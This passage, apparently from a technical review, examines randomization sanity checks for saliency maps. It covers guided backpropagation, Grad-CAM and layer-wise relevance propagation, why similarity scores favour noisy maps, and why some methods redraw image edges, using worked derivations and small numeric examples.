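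Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld make this argument in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. MNIST is the extreme case, but they suspect that ImageNet has the same problem, because its photographs tend to show one centred object that matches the label. They describe the task as a confounder, something that influences both sides of a comparison: it determines what the trained network learns and also which images the experimenter looks at. To correct for it, they would compare the maps over several tasks $t$ that could include the same image $x$:

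$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(\mathrm{Map}(x; M_t) - \mathrm{Map}(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random one. The 2018 experiments correspond to a sum over ordinary tasks only.

Yona and Greenfeld built three tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both were right 99% of the time. In the third, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and gave the pair the label of the picture from a chosen group of five classes. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on this task.

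On all three tasks, the guided backpropagation maps differed clearly between the trained and random networks. The raw gradient maps shown for the second and third tasks did too. For the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map marked only the espresso, while the random network's map marked both pictures. Yona and Greenfeld judged the differences by eye from example maps, so their size is uncertain. But the examples still refute the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to the weights.

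But they don't fully explain the 2018 result. Adebayo and colleagues applied both methods to the same photographs, and randomizing the network changed the raw gradient maps but not the guided backpropagation maps. If the trained and random networks had depended on the same pixels, a good method should have given similar maps for both, and the raw gradient didn't. A defender of guided backpropagation has to argue that the raw gradient maps changed for some reason other than the networks depending on different pixels.

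### Noise lowers the similarity score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make that argument in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They found that guided backpropagation, which does badly when researchers randomize the network, does well when they damage the photograph instead. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 regions that a method scored highest with blurred patches, one after another, and recorded how fast the network's confidence in the class fell. They did this for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. The regions that guided backpropagation picked mattered substantially more than those picked by the raw gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. The same was true of several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that some of these researchers had helped invent.

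Their first explanation is that noise lowers the similarity score. For two unrelated speckled maps, the covariance in the SSIM formula is about zero and the variances are large, so the factor that compares patterns is almost zero. Binder and colleagues proved that no map with non-negative covariance has a lower expected score than a map with zero covariance. A method that outputs random speckle therefore gets the best possible result.

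For example, suppose a quarter of a map's variance comes from a pattern that randomization leaves unchanged, and three quarters from speckle that is different for every network. The correlation between the maps before and after randomization is then only 0.25. A second method that shows the same pattern without the speckle would get a correlation of 1 and look far worse, though the pattern is equally insensitive to the weights in both methods.

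Other measures have the same problem. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for the average squared difference. Two unrelated maps have an average squared difference of 2 if both are scaled to an average squared value of 1 and their scores average about zero. In their experiments, the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2. They also objected to scaling a map by its largest value, because a single extreme pixel sets the scale for all the others.

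Regular patterns cause the opposite error, a high similarity score for maps that have changed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, randomizing the Faster R-CNN detector produced guided backpropagation maps with a checkerboard texture. The checkerboard shifted across the image as the weights changed, but SSIM stayed high because the texture was similar.

Low resolution probably keeps Grad-CAM's scores high too. Smoothness affects SSIM, and two coarse blobs from quite different networks can easily overlap if the object is in the middle of the photograph. A useful control would be to measure how similar the Grad-CAM maps of unrelated photographs are. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether a similarity of 0.6 between two Grad-CAM maps is high.

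The result with blurred patches is weaker evidence because another test of faithfulness does not support it. In that test, called remove-and-retrain, experimenters delete the highlighted pixels from all the images, train a new network on what is left, and measure how much accuracy it loses. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) used it in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* and concluded that the features marked by guided backpropagation were not important to the network. However, a retrained network may learn to use clues that the original ignored, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring creates odd images and that other ways of altering a photograph would give other results. The conflict Binder and colleagues found is real, but it doesn't show that guided backpropagation is faithful.

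### What remains when the top layers are random

The second explanation is that the cascade starts at the top of the network. Until it reaches the lower layers, their trained weights still determine what the random layers above them can respond to. If a pixel doesn't affect the lower layers' output, it can't affect the network's output, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after the upper layers are randomized.

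Binder and colleagues showed this on VGG-16 by leaving everything up to layer 12 unchanged and randomizing the rest five times. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to make maps for photographs labelled "tench", "golf ball" and "church". The outline of the fish, the flagstick, the ball and the hole stayed visible in every version, and the maps still showed the lake and the grass as unimportant.

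The lower layers also affect which regions stand out. A unit in the first random layer adds up the activations below it, each multiplied by a random weight. An activation of 10 usually contributes more to that sum than an activation of 1, because neither has an advantage in its weight. Suppose the $n_L$ large activations are each at least $K$ times as big as any of the $n_S$ small ones, and the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the large activations together raise the unit's sum, the probability that the small ones raise it by at least as much is at most

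$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

With $K = 5$, this is about 6% if there are equal numbers of large and small activations, and about 12% if there are four times as many small ones. So the parts of the photograph that strongly activated the trained layers usually still dominate, even though the network's answer is now nonsense. The proof covers one unit, not a stack of layers, but Binder and colleagues saw the same thing in their maps for VGG-16.

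Networks with skip connections change even less when researchers randomize a single layer. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer at a time in ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. A saliency map that changed completely after such a randomization would misrepresent a network that had hardly changed.

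These arguments are convincing for the early stages of the cascade and for the version of the test that randomizes one layer. They are much weaker for the last stage, when every layer has been randomized. Guided backpropagation produced the same map even then. Some similarity could still come from the photograph, as in the example with one object, but not from trained features in the lower layers.

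Binder and colleagues agree that changing the weights should change the explanation, and they would use the similarity score to check whether randomization changes a method's maps at all. But they object to using the score to rank the methods that pass.

### Two revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test. To deal with noise, their first version applies the idea behind SmoothGrad to every method. It makes 50 noisy copies of the photograph, averages the original network's maps for them, does the same for the randomized network, and compares the two averages. They also randomized the network from the bottom layer upward, so that trained lower layers couldn't keep passing on their features.

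They tested seven methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. As Binder's argument predicts, the raw gradient and SmoothGrad did worse once averaging had removed some of the noise, with strongly higher SSIM scores, while guided backpropagation's scores barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank by only roughly a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Using up to 300 copies made little further difference, so either this kind of averaging leaves much of the noise or most of the gap has another cause.

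Their second version does without a similarity measure. It is based on entropy, which measures how evenly a map's scores spread over a set of ranges, or bins. If $p_i$ is the share of pixels whose score falls into bin $i$, the entropy of a map $e$ and the result of the test are

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $\hat e$ is the map for a completely randomized network. Hedström and colleagues expect a random network's map to be less informative and more disorderly, so a good method should give a clearly positive $q$. For example, suppose the trained network's map has three quarters of its pixels in one bin and a quarter in another, which gives an entropy of 0.56. If randomization spreads the pixels evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and $q$ is about 1.5.

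This changes the ranking more thoroughly. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet photographs, and on the small network LeNet with MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was best in every setting, and none of the maps for random networks became as disorderly as random scores. They concluded that all ten methods perform poorly in absolute terms.

That conclusion depends on entropy being the right thing to measure, and it may not be. The revised tests remove known biases, but the second one introduces new ones. Entropy ignores where the scores are, so if randomization moved every bright pixel from the bird to the sky without changing its value, $q$ would be zero even though the map now highlighted a different part of the image. Entropy also puts the raw gradient at a disadvantage, because a map that already looks like noise has little room to become more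 disorderly, whereas SSIM had favored the raw gradient.

### How researchers use the test now

In applied work, the randomization test is now often one of several checks. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs and tested whether its predictions depended on the hand or on the classroom behind it. They made Grad-CAM maps, measured how the prediction changed as they removed or restored the highlighted pixels, and randomized the weights in a cascade. They describe the randomization as checking that a map depends on the learned weights and not on the edges in the image, and they report that the checks together confirm that the predictions depend on the signing hand.

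If Grad-CAM maps collapse under randomization, the method isn't a fixed edge filter, though maps this coarse could hardly trace fine edges anyway. Edges may still play a part, because a trained network may have learned to respond to certain ones, and its maps would then depend on both the weights and the edges. Passing the test also doesn't make a map faithful, so the evidence for the hand has to come from removing and restoring pixels, which changes the network's input.

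The same applies to *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), which cites Grad-CAM maps as evidence that a plant disease classifier relies on the damaged parts of leaves. That claim is about location, and randomizing the weights can't confirm it.

Researchers also use random networks as a control for methods other than saliency maps. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), by Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison, reports that automated measures of how interpretable these features are do not separate trained language models from randomly initialized ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders with random baselines.

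### Which of the 2018 verdicts survive

The verdict against guided backpropagation still holds for the usual case, a ReLU network classifying photographs of one main object. Khakzar and colleagues also found it insensitive when they randomized a ResNet-50 from the last layer to the first. But its maps do change when two objects compete, and in a network without ReLUs its special rule has nothing to act on. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* tested such a network, EfficientDet-D0, where guided backpropagation behaved like the raw gradient and its map turned to noise under randomization. Anyone who wants to use guided backpropagation should first show that its maps respond to the weights for their network and task, though on ordinary photographs they probably won't.

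The raw gradient still passes the randomization test, but passing means less than it seemed to in 2018. Speckle may account for much of the gradient's low similarity scores, so those scores don't show that it is a better explanation than a smoother map. The test also wasn't needed to show that the gradient depends on the weights, since it is the derivative of a function that the weights define.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the verdict remains mixed. The critics and Adebayo and colleagues largely agree on the measurements but disagree about whether to judge a map by its signed values or by how it looks. Kokhlikyan and colleagues sensibly advise computing the map with and without the multiplication to see how much of the visible structure disappears.

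Grad-CAM's pass is the least secure, because it relies on visible changes in the maps and no measure used so far handles smooth blobs well. Guided Grad-CAM's failure is also uncertain, because the original maps show signs of a coding error. Khakzar and colleagues treated Guided Grad-CAM as having the same faults as guided backpropagation and left it out of their comparison, so their work can't settle whether its multiplied map ignores the weights.

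## Why some methods redraw the edges of the input

Some saliency maps still show the outline of a bird or a digit after most of the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. At least three operations can produce this outline: a convolution followed by a ReLU, a backward pass that discards negative signals, and multiplication by the input image. Each operation affects different methods, and the outline is usable as evidence about the network in only some of these cases.

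### A convolution followed by a ReLU

Adebayo and colleagues derived the raw gradient of a very small convolutional network. One 3-by-3 filter slides over a greyscale image, a ReLU follows at every position, and the output is the sum of all the ReLU outputs. The calculation is easier to follow on a single row of pixels. With filter weights $(w_{-1}, w_0, w_1)$, the unit at position $p$ has the input $z_p = w_{-1}x_{p-1} + w_0x_p + w_1x_{p+1}$, and the network's output is $l(x) = \sum_p \mathrm{ReLU}(z_p)$. Let $a_p$ be 1 if the unit is active, meaning that $z_p$ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Pixel $i$ affects only three units, so its gradient is

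$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_i} = a_{i+1}w_{-1} + a_i w_0 + a_{i-1}w_1$$

The same three weights apply at every pixel, so two pixels can have different gradients only if different units around them are active. In a uniform region, the units are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, some units may switch on or off, which changes the gradient.

Take a row of five 0s followed by five 1s, and ignore the borders:

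| Filter | Active units | Gradient at the ten pixels |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2, −1) | all except the one over the last 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, −2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, −3, 1) | the first five | −1, −1, −1, −1, −2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | all | 3 everywhere |

With the first filter, the unit over the last 0 has the input −1 · 0 + 2 · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1, so it is inactive. If it were active, the gradient would be −1 + 2 − 1 = 0 at every pixel. Because it is inactive, the pixel beneath it loses the weight 2 and the pixels on either side lose the weight −1, which leaves a gradient of 1, −2, 1 at those three pixels. The second filter has quite different weights, but its gradient also marks the step. The third filter's gradient doesn't, because a filter with only positive weights never makes a unit inactive on an image without negative values.

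The exact numbers assume that a unit with an input of exactly 0 is active. Many programs treat it as inactive, in which case the first two filters would give −1, 2, −1 and 1, −3, 1 around the step and 0 elsewhere, while (1, 1, 1) would give a ramp of 0, 1, 2, 3, because its units have an input of exactly 0 over black pixels. If the left half were dark grey rather than black, (1, 1, 1) would give 3 everywhere under either rule.

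This map resembles the output of a Sobel filter, except that a Sobel filter responds more strongly to a bigger jump in brightness. Here, a step from 0 to 0.01 switches off the same unit as a step from 0 to 1 and produces the same gradient.

Adebayo and colleagues found that several methods acted like edge detectors on their small network, and they suggested that its convolutional structure was responsible. They said only that "perhaps" something similar applies to stacked layers, and this caution is sensible. In their network every ReLU receives a backward signal of 1, so guided backpropagation has no negative signals to discard and gives the same map as the raw gradient. Their derivation therefore can't explain why the two methods behave so differently in larger networks, where the backward signals vary in size and sign.

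### How guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel analyzed a network with a convolutional layer of $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. All the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. They proved that if $N$ is large enough, the guided backpropagation map for any class is approximately the input image.

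The proof looks at one small patch of the image at a time. Let $y$ be the list of pixel values in the patch, $w_i$ the weights of filter $i$, and $v_i$ the backward signal that reaches that filter's unit. A filter is active on the patch if $w_i \cdot y > 0$. The backward pass adds up the active filters, each multiplied by its signal:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(v_i)\,\mathbf 1[w_i\cdot y>0]\,w_i$$

For the raw gradient $h(v) = v$, and for guided backpropagation $h(v) = \max(v, 0)$. With many filters, this sum is close to $N$ times its expected value. The signals and the filters are independent, so the expected value splits into two factors:

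$$\mathbb E[h(v)]\cdot\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1[w\cdot y>0]\,w\big] = \mathbb E[h(v)]\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert y\rVert$ is the length of $y$, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The second factor points in the direction of the patch because the forward ReLU keeps only the half of the filters that point towards it, and their components in other directions cancel out. For the raw gradient, the first factor is the average of positive and negative signals, which is 0, so the patch disappears. Guided backpropagation sets the negative signals to 0, so the average is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is positive, and the patch remains. Adding all the patches back in their places produces the image.

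A small example shows the effect of discarding negative signals. Suppose a patch has two equally bright pixels, (1, 1), and four filters are active on it:

| Filter | Backward signal | Contribution to the raw gradient | Contribution to guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.5 | (1.0, 0.5) | (1.0, 0.5) |
| (1, 2) | −0.5 | (−0.5, −1.0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | −0.4 | (−0.4, 0) | (0, 0) |
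| (0, 1) | 0.4 | (0, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) |
| Sum | | (0.1, −0.1) | (1.0, 0.9) |

The raw gradient doesn't resemble the patch, while the guided backpropagation map nearly matches it. Different positive signals would change the match somewhat, but these differences average out over hundreds of filters.

One step of the proof assumes that all patches have the same length, which isn't true of a photograph. Without that assumption, the formula divides each patch by its own length, which produces a version of the image with its dark parts brightened. The weights don't have to be normally distributed, though. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, proved a similar result for any weights that have no preferred direction, and extended it to other methods that remove negative terms from the backward pass. On VGG-16, random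 weights drawn from a ring gave maps about as similar to the image as normally distributed weights did. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which do have preferred directions, gave clearly worse matches.

Small filters matter because the number of filters needed grows with the number of values in a patch. A 3-by-3 colour patch has 27 values, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 filters are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each unit has a weight for every value in the image, and a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has more than 150,000 values. In their experiment, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable guided backpropagation map of a tabby cat, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even when they shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and used 70,000 hidden units, the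 fully connected network's map was less clear than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Nie and colleagues also proved that the raw gradient and deconvolution give approximately random noise in this kind of random network. Deconvolution also discards negative backward signals, but it ignores whether a unit was active on the image, so it doesn't select the filters that match the patch. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group of units, changes the result for deconvolution. The backward pass then goes through the units with the largest values, which were usually active. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to their random network, the deconvolution map became recognisable, while the raw gradient map remained noise.

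### From the whole image to its edges

The theorem predicts a copy of the photograph rather than its edges, and in a random VGG-16, guided backpropagation does produce a finely detailed copy. Edges appear after training because the first layer then has filters that respond to stripes and edges. Uniform patches activate few of these filters, so they mostly disappear from the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches.

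To see which layers do this, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the layers above it random. The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the more of the background disappeared from the map. Using trained weights in the fully connected layers at the top made almost no difference. In a second experiment, they left only one layer random. The map was blurry when that was the first convolutional layer, sharp but with much of the background when it was a layer in the middle, and sharp with a clean background when it was one of the last convolutional layers.

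So the edges in a guided backpropagation map depend on trained weights, mainly those of the early layers. This conflicts with the result of Adebayo and colleagues that the map stays the same until every layer is random. Sixt and colleagues found that randomizing the early layers changes the map, and confirmed that a bug in the earlier code had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical. In their results, randomizing the later layers, including some convolutional ones, still changed the maps very little. The criticism that guided backpropagation maps don't depend on trained weights therefore holds for the layers that turn features into an answer, but not for the first few layers. The comparison of X-ray maps from a trained and a completely random network may need repeating for the same reason.

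Nie and colleagues also compared guided backpropagation maps from a trained VGG-16 with the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts the value of each pixel's left neighbour from the pixel's own value. The two look very similar at first glance, but guided backpropagation removes some background edges that the detector keeps. Guided backpropagation behaves like an edge detector followed by a filter that selects certain patches, and the trained convolutional layers provide both.

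This selection hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes for each of 10,000 photographs, and the average distance between the two maps was far smaller for guided backpropagation than for the raw gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The raw gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map barely changed even though the network's answer was completely different, which counts against guided backpropagation. The large changes in the raw gradient are weaker evidence in its favour, since two noisy maps are far apart whether or not the difference has anything to do with the class.

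Their explanation for the insensitivity to class is weaker than these measurements. They note that the weights of two units in the first fully connected layer have very similar distributions, and infer that the maps for the two units are almost the same. But units with the same distribution of weights can apply those weights to different inputs. For example, the lists (3, −1, 0) and (0, 3, −1) have the same distribution but would give different maps.

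### How later layers lose their influence

The proof for guided backpropagation relies on averaging over many filters. The matrices without negative entries that Sixt and colleagues blamed for other failures come from the "z⁺-rule", which passes only positive contributions backward. Each unit has a relevance, its share of the class score, and divides it among the units below in proportion to how much each of them raised its value. If $h_i$ is the activation of lower unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from it to upper unit $j$, the rule is

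$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(w_{ij}h_i, 0)}{\sum_k \max(w_{kj}h_k, 0)}\,R_j$$

For a given image, this multiplies the relevances of the upper layer by a matrix with no negative entries, whose columns each add up to 1. The whole backward pass is a product of such matrices. Suppose a network has two units in every layer, and each layer's matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3\\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

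The next table shows the relevances that reach the bottom layer when all the relevance in the top layer is on the "cat" unit, and when it is all on the "dog" unit.

| Layers passed | All relevance on "cat" | All relevance on "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| 3 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.53, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.58, 0.42) |
| 10 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.599, 0.401) |

After ten layers, the product of the matrices is almost

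$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.6\\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has two identical columns, so it has rank one. Every output is therefore a multiple of (0.6, 0.4), and all outputs look the same after scaling.

Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens for any sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit, provided that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The columns of a non-negative matrix have no negative entries, so the angle between any two is at most 90 degrees. Each further multiplication replaces the columns with weighted sums of them, using non-negative weights, so their directions can only move closer together. In a simulation with matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, the differences in direction fell below the computer's numerical precision after seven multiplications.

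Convolutional layers slow this down, because a small filter mixes only nearby positions. The details around each position can then become fixed while the top layers still determine which parts of the map are bright. Sixt and colleagues saw this in a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that uses a different rule for the fully connected layers. When they randomized the weights of VGG-16, the maps changed mostly because different regions became brighter or darker, while the local detail stayed the same. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so a few small filters are enough to mix the whole image.

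Deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop and the common form of layer-wise relevance propagation all use the z⁺-rule. Other versions of layer-wise relevance propagation subtract some of the negative contributions, but the most common of these converged too. PatternAttribution, which multiplies the weights by patterns estimated from the data, converged in the experiments, but there is no proof that it must. Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and RectGrad (a relative of guided backpropagation that uses a threshold) apply a ReLU in the backward pass, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

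DeepLIFT, the exception, tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but a negative weight moves relevance between the two. When Sixt and colleagues blocked these transfers, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods, which is good evidence that the loss of negative terms causes the problem.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect without randomizing any weights. They replaced the relevances at one layer with random numbers, repeated this with different ones, and compared the results at the bottom of the network. For every modified method except DeepLIFT, the two results reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The maps for the correct class and a random class were almost identical, with a structural similarity very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the methods that don't converge. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, layer-wise relevance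 propagation gave virtually the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel". Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed this because the usual test images contain only one kind of object.

Zheng and colleagues dispute part of this account. When they set most of the weights in VGG-16's upper layers to zero instead of randomizing them, much of the map's detail disappeared, which would not happen if the later layers had no influence. They conclude that randomizing weights preserves the match between the backward signals and the activations, while deleting weights destroys it. Their experiment rules out complete insensitivity to the later layers, but it is less of a problem for the theorem, since convolutional layers converge more slowly and the theorem excludes some matrices with many zeros.

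### Multiplication by the input image

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients can show an outline for a simpler reason, which is that they multiply gradients by the image. Adebayo and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying an image by two sets of random numbers in place of gradients. They found that the structure of the image dominates the product, especially for images with many zeros. Suppose four pixels have the values (10, 10, 1, 1). Multiplying them by (0.5, −1, 0.8, −0.6) gives (5, −10, 0.8, −0.6), and multiplying them by (−0.7, 0.4, −0.9, 1) gives (−7, 4, −0.9, 1). The two sets of random numbers are unrelated, but the first two pixels have the largest magnitudes both times.

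How far the image dominates depends on its contrast. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If the random numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0, the correlation between the logarithms of the two maps' magnitudes is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\log x)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log x) + \pi^2/8}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\log x)$ is the variance of the logarithm of the pixel values. If half the pixels are twice as bright as the rest, $r$ is only 0.09. At ten times as bright it is 0.52, and at a hundred times 0.81. The outline of a white digit on black therefore survives almost any gradient, while a low-contrast photograph can vanish in the noise. The signs of the products remain random in every case.

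*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* points out that DeepLIFT also multiplies by the input or its difference from a baseline. Its maps can therefore show the outline of the input even though the network's later layers still influence them.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, took this further by changing the image without changing anything the network computes from it. They trained a fully connected network with three layers on MNIST digits, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. It was right 98.3% of the time. They then made a second network with the same weights for images in which every pixel was lower by 1, so that black was −1 and white 0. To cancel the shift, they adjusted the biases, the constants that each unit in the first layer adds to its weighted sum. If $m$ is the shift and $b_1$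 the original bias, the new bias is

$$b_2 = b_1 - w\cdot m$$

and $w\cdot(x+m) + b_2 = w\cdot x + b_1$. Every unit in the second network therefore has the same value as in the first, and both networks have the same outputs and gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should give the same map for both.

They repeated the comparison with two other shifts, one with a checkerboard pattern and one based on a hand-drawn cat:

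| Method | Every pixel lowered by 1 | Checkerboard or cat added |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | same map | same map |
| Guided backpropagation | same map | same map |
| Gradient times input | different | different |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | different | different |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline at the darkest pixel value | same map | different |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | different | different |
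| PatternAttribution | same map | same map |

The entries in the last column for the raw gradient and guided backpropagation follow from the derivation, which works for any fixed shift. SmoothGrad behaves like whichever method it averages.

Gradient times input fails because any pixel coded as 0 is dark in the map. In the original coding, the black background is 0, so only the digit can be bright. The shift makes the white digit 0 instead, so the digit disappears and only the background can be bright. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 has the same fault. Using the darkest value in the data as the baseline avoids it, because the baseline moves down by 1 with the image and the difference between them stays the same. If a checkerboard is added to the image instead, the baseline stays uniform, so the pattern enters the map.

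To make gradient times input produce a chosen picture $\hat s$, in this case a cat, for one image, Kindermans and colleagues solved $(x + m)\cdot G = \hat s$ for the shift $m$ at each pixel, where $G$ is the raw gradient. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit remained visible. The resulting maps show a cat in the explanation for a handwritten digit, although the second network's biases cancel the shift completely.

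It is debatable whether the two maps should be the same. Gradient times input estimates how the output would change if a pixel became 0. In the second network, setting a pixel of the cat to 0 would change the output, because the biases would still subtract the cat's contribution after it had been removed. The estimate is right about that change, but 0 no longer represents a missing feature. If the baseline for Integrated Gradients includes the same shift as the images, the two maps are identical, so the fault lies in the choice of baseline and not in the formula. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, also attributes this kind of failure to choices that researchers leave unstated, such as the baseline.

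The construction also needs a separate bias for every unit in the first layer. A convolutional filter normally has the same bias at every position, which can cancel a uniform shift but generally not the image of a cat. This makes the experiment impractical as an attack on ordinary image classifiers. It still demonstrates convincingly how the input enters these maps, because the cat is visible in the map but has no effect on the network's answer.

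### Could the edges appear because networks use edges?

A defender of saliency maps can reply that object outlines are useful for classification, so a faithful map should show them. Whether this reply works depends on what produced the outlines in the map.

An outline in a raw gradient map can accurately show that the network responds to edges. The small network with the filter (−1, 2, −1) gives 0 for every uniform image and 1 for the image with the step, so its output depends on the edge. With the filter (1, 1, 1), the output is three times the total brightness, and the map is correctly flat. But a network with a random filter may respond to edges without having learned anything about objects, so even an accurate outline may not explain how a network recognises a bird.

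The reply is weaker for guided backpropagation and the z⁺ methods. Their maps can show which parts of the image get through the early layers of a trained network, and those layers often do respond to edges. But the maps can't show that the edges led to one answer rather than another, because they are almost the same for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel". Sixt and colleagues also point to a 2019 study by Geirhos and colleagues, in which networks relied more on texture than on shape. The networks classified a picture with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant as an elephant, yet guided backpropagation and the z⁺ methods tend to highlight contours. This doesn't settle the matter, since texture contains small edges too, but it makes it risky to treat a clear outline as evidence that the network used the object's shape.

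Zheng and colleagues defend these maps differently, arguing that they show the information the network takes from the image rather than each pixel's importance. They fed guided backpropagation maps back into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 as if the maps were photographs. When the evidence for the original answer survived, that answer was more likely to be correct. This suggests that the maps preserve something the network can use, but so would a partial copy of the photograph, which is what the theorem of Nie and colleagues predicts. Binder and colleagues provide better support. They found that guided backpropagation clearly outperforms several gradient-based methods in occlusion tests, although such tests concern the location of important regions, not their edges.

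When a method multiplies the gradient by the input, we can't explain the outline in the map by saying that the network uses edges. The same outline appears when random numbers replace the gradient, so it gives no reason to think the network used it. The network may still use edges, but the evidence for that has to come from the gradient itself, including its signs.

Insensitivity to the later layers may also do little harm in some applications. Sixt and colleagues give the example of a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The disease affects the whole brain, and local features are enough to predict it, so the later layers have little conflicting evidence to combine. A map of what the early layers respond to might be adequate there, as long as a doctor doesn't use it to find out why the network chose one diagnosis over another.

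## Why raw gradient maps look noisy

The raw gradient map of a photograph usually looks like scattered dots. The dots may be denser over the object, but many fall on plain sky or grass, and neighbouring pixels often have very different values. Backpropagation gives the derivative exactly, apart from rounding, so the scatter isn't a calculation error.

When Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad, they listed several possible reasons for the dots. The map may be faithful because the network really does base its answer on pixels scattered across the image. The derivative may be a poor measure of importance, for instance if the class score has levelled off. They themselves proposed that the derivative changes sharply with tiny changes to the image, so its value for any one image means little. Later researchers added that the dots may depend on chance events in training, or on the choice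 to differentiate the class score rather than the probability. Several of these reasons can apply to the same map.

### Derivatives that fluctuate

Smilkov and colleagues took a photograph, added a faint random pattern, and moved in small steps from the original to the altered version. The two images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every step correctly. But the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel changed a great deal along the way, even compared with the largest derivative in the map.

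A score that depends on one pixel shows how this can happen. The score of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks. Suppose that, as the pixel gets brighter, the score alternately rises with slope 3 and falls with slope −1, and that each piece is 0.01 wide:

| Brightness | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The score rises by 0.02 for every 0.02 increase in brightness, so from a distance the function looks like a line with slope 1. But its derivative is always 3 or −1. At a brightness of 0.015 it is −1, so brightening the pixel by 0.001 lowers the score by 0.001, but brightening it by 0.2, which a person could see, raises the score by 0.2. If thousands of pixels each have a zigzag like this, their derivatives will be a jumble of 3s and −1s, even though every pixel has the same effect over larger changes.

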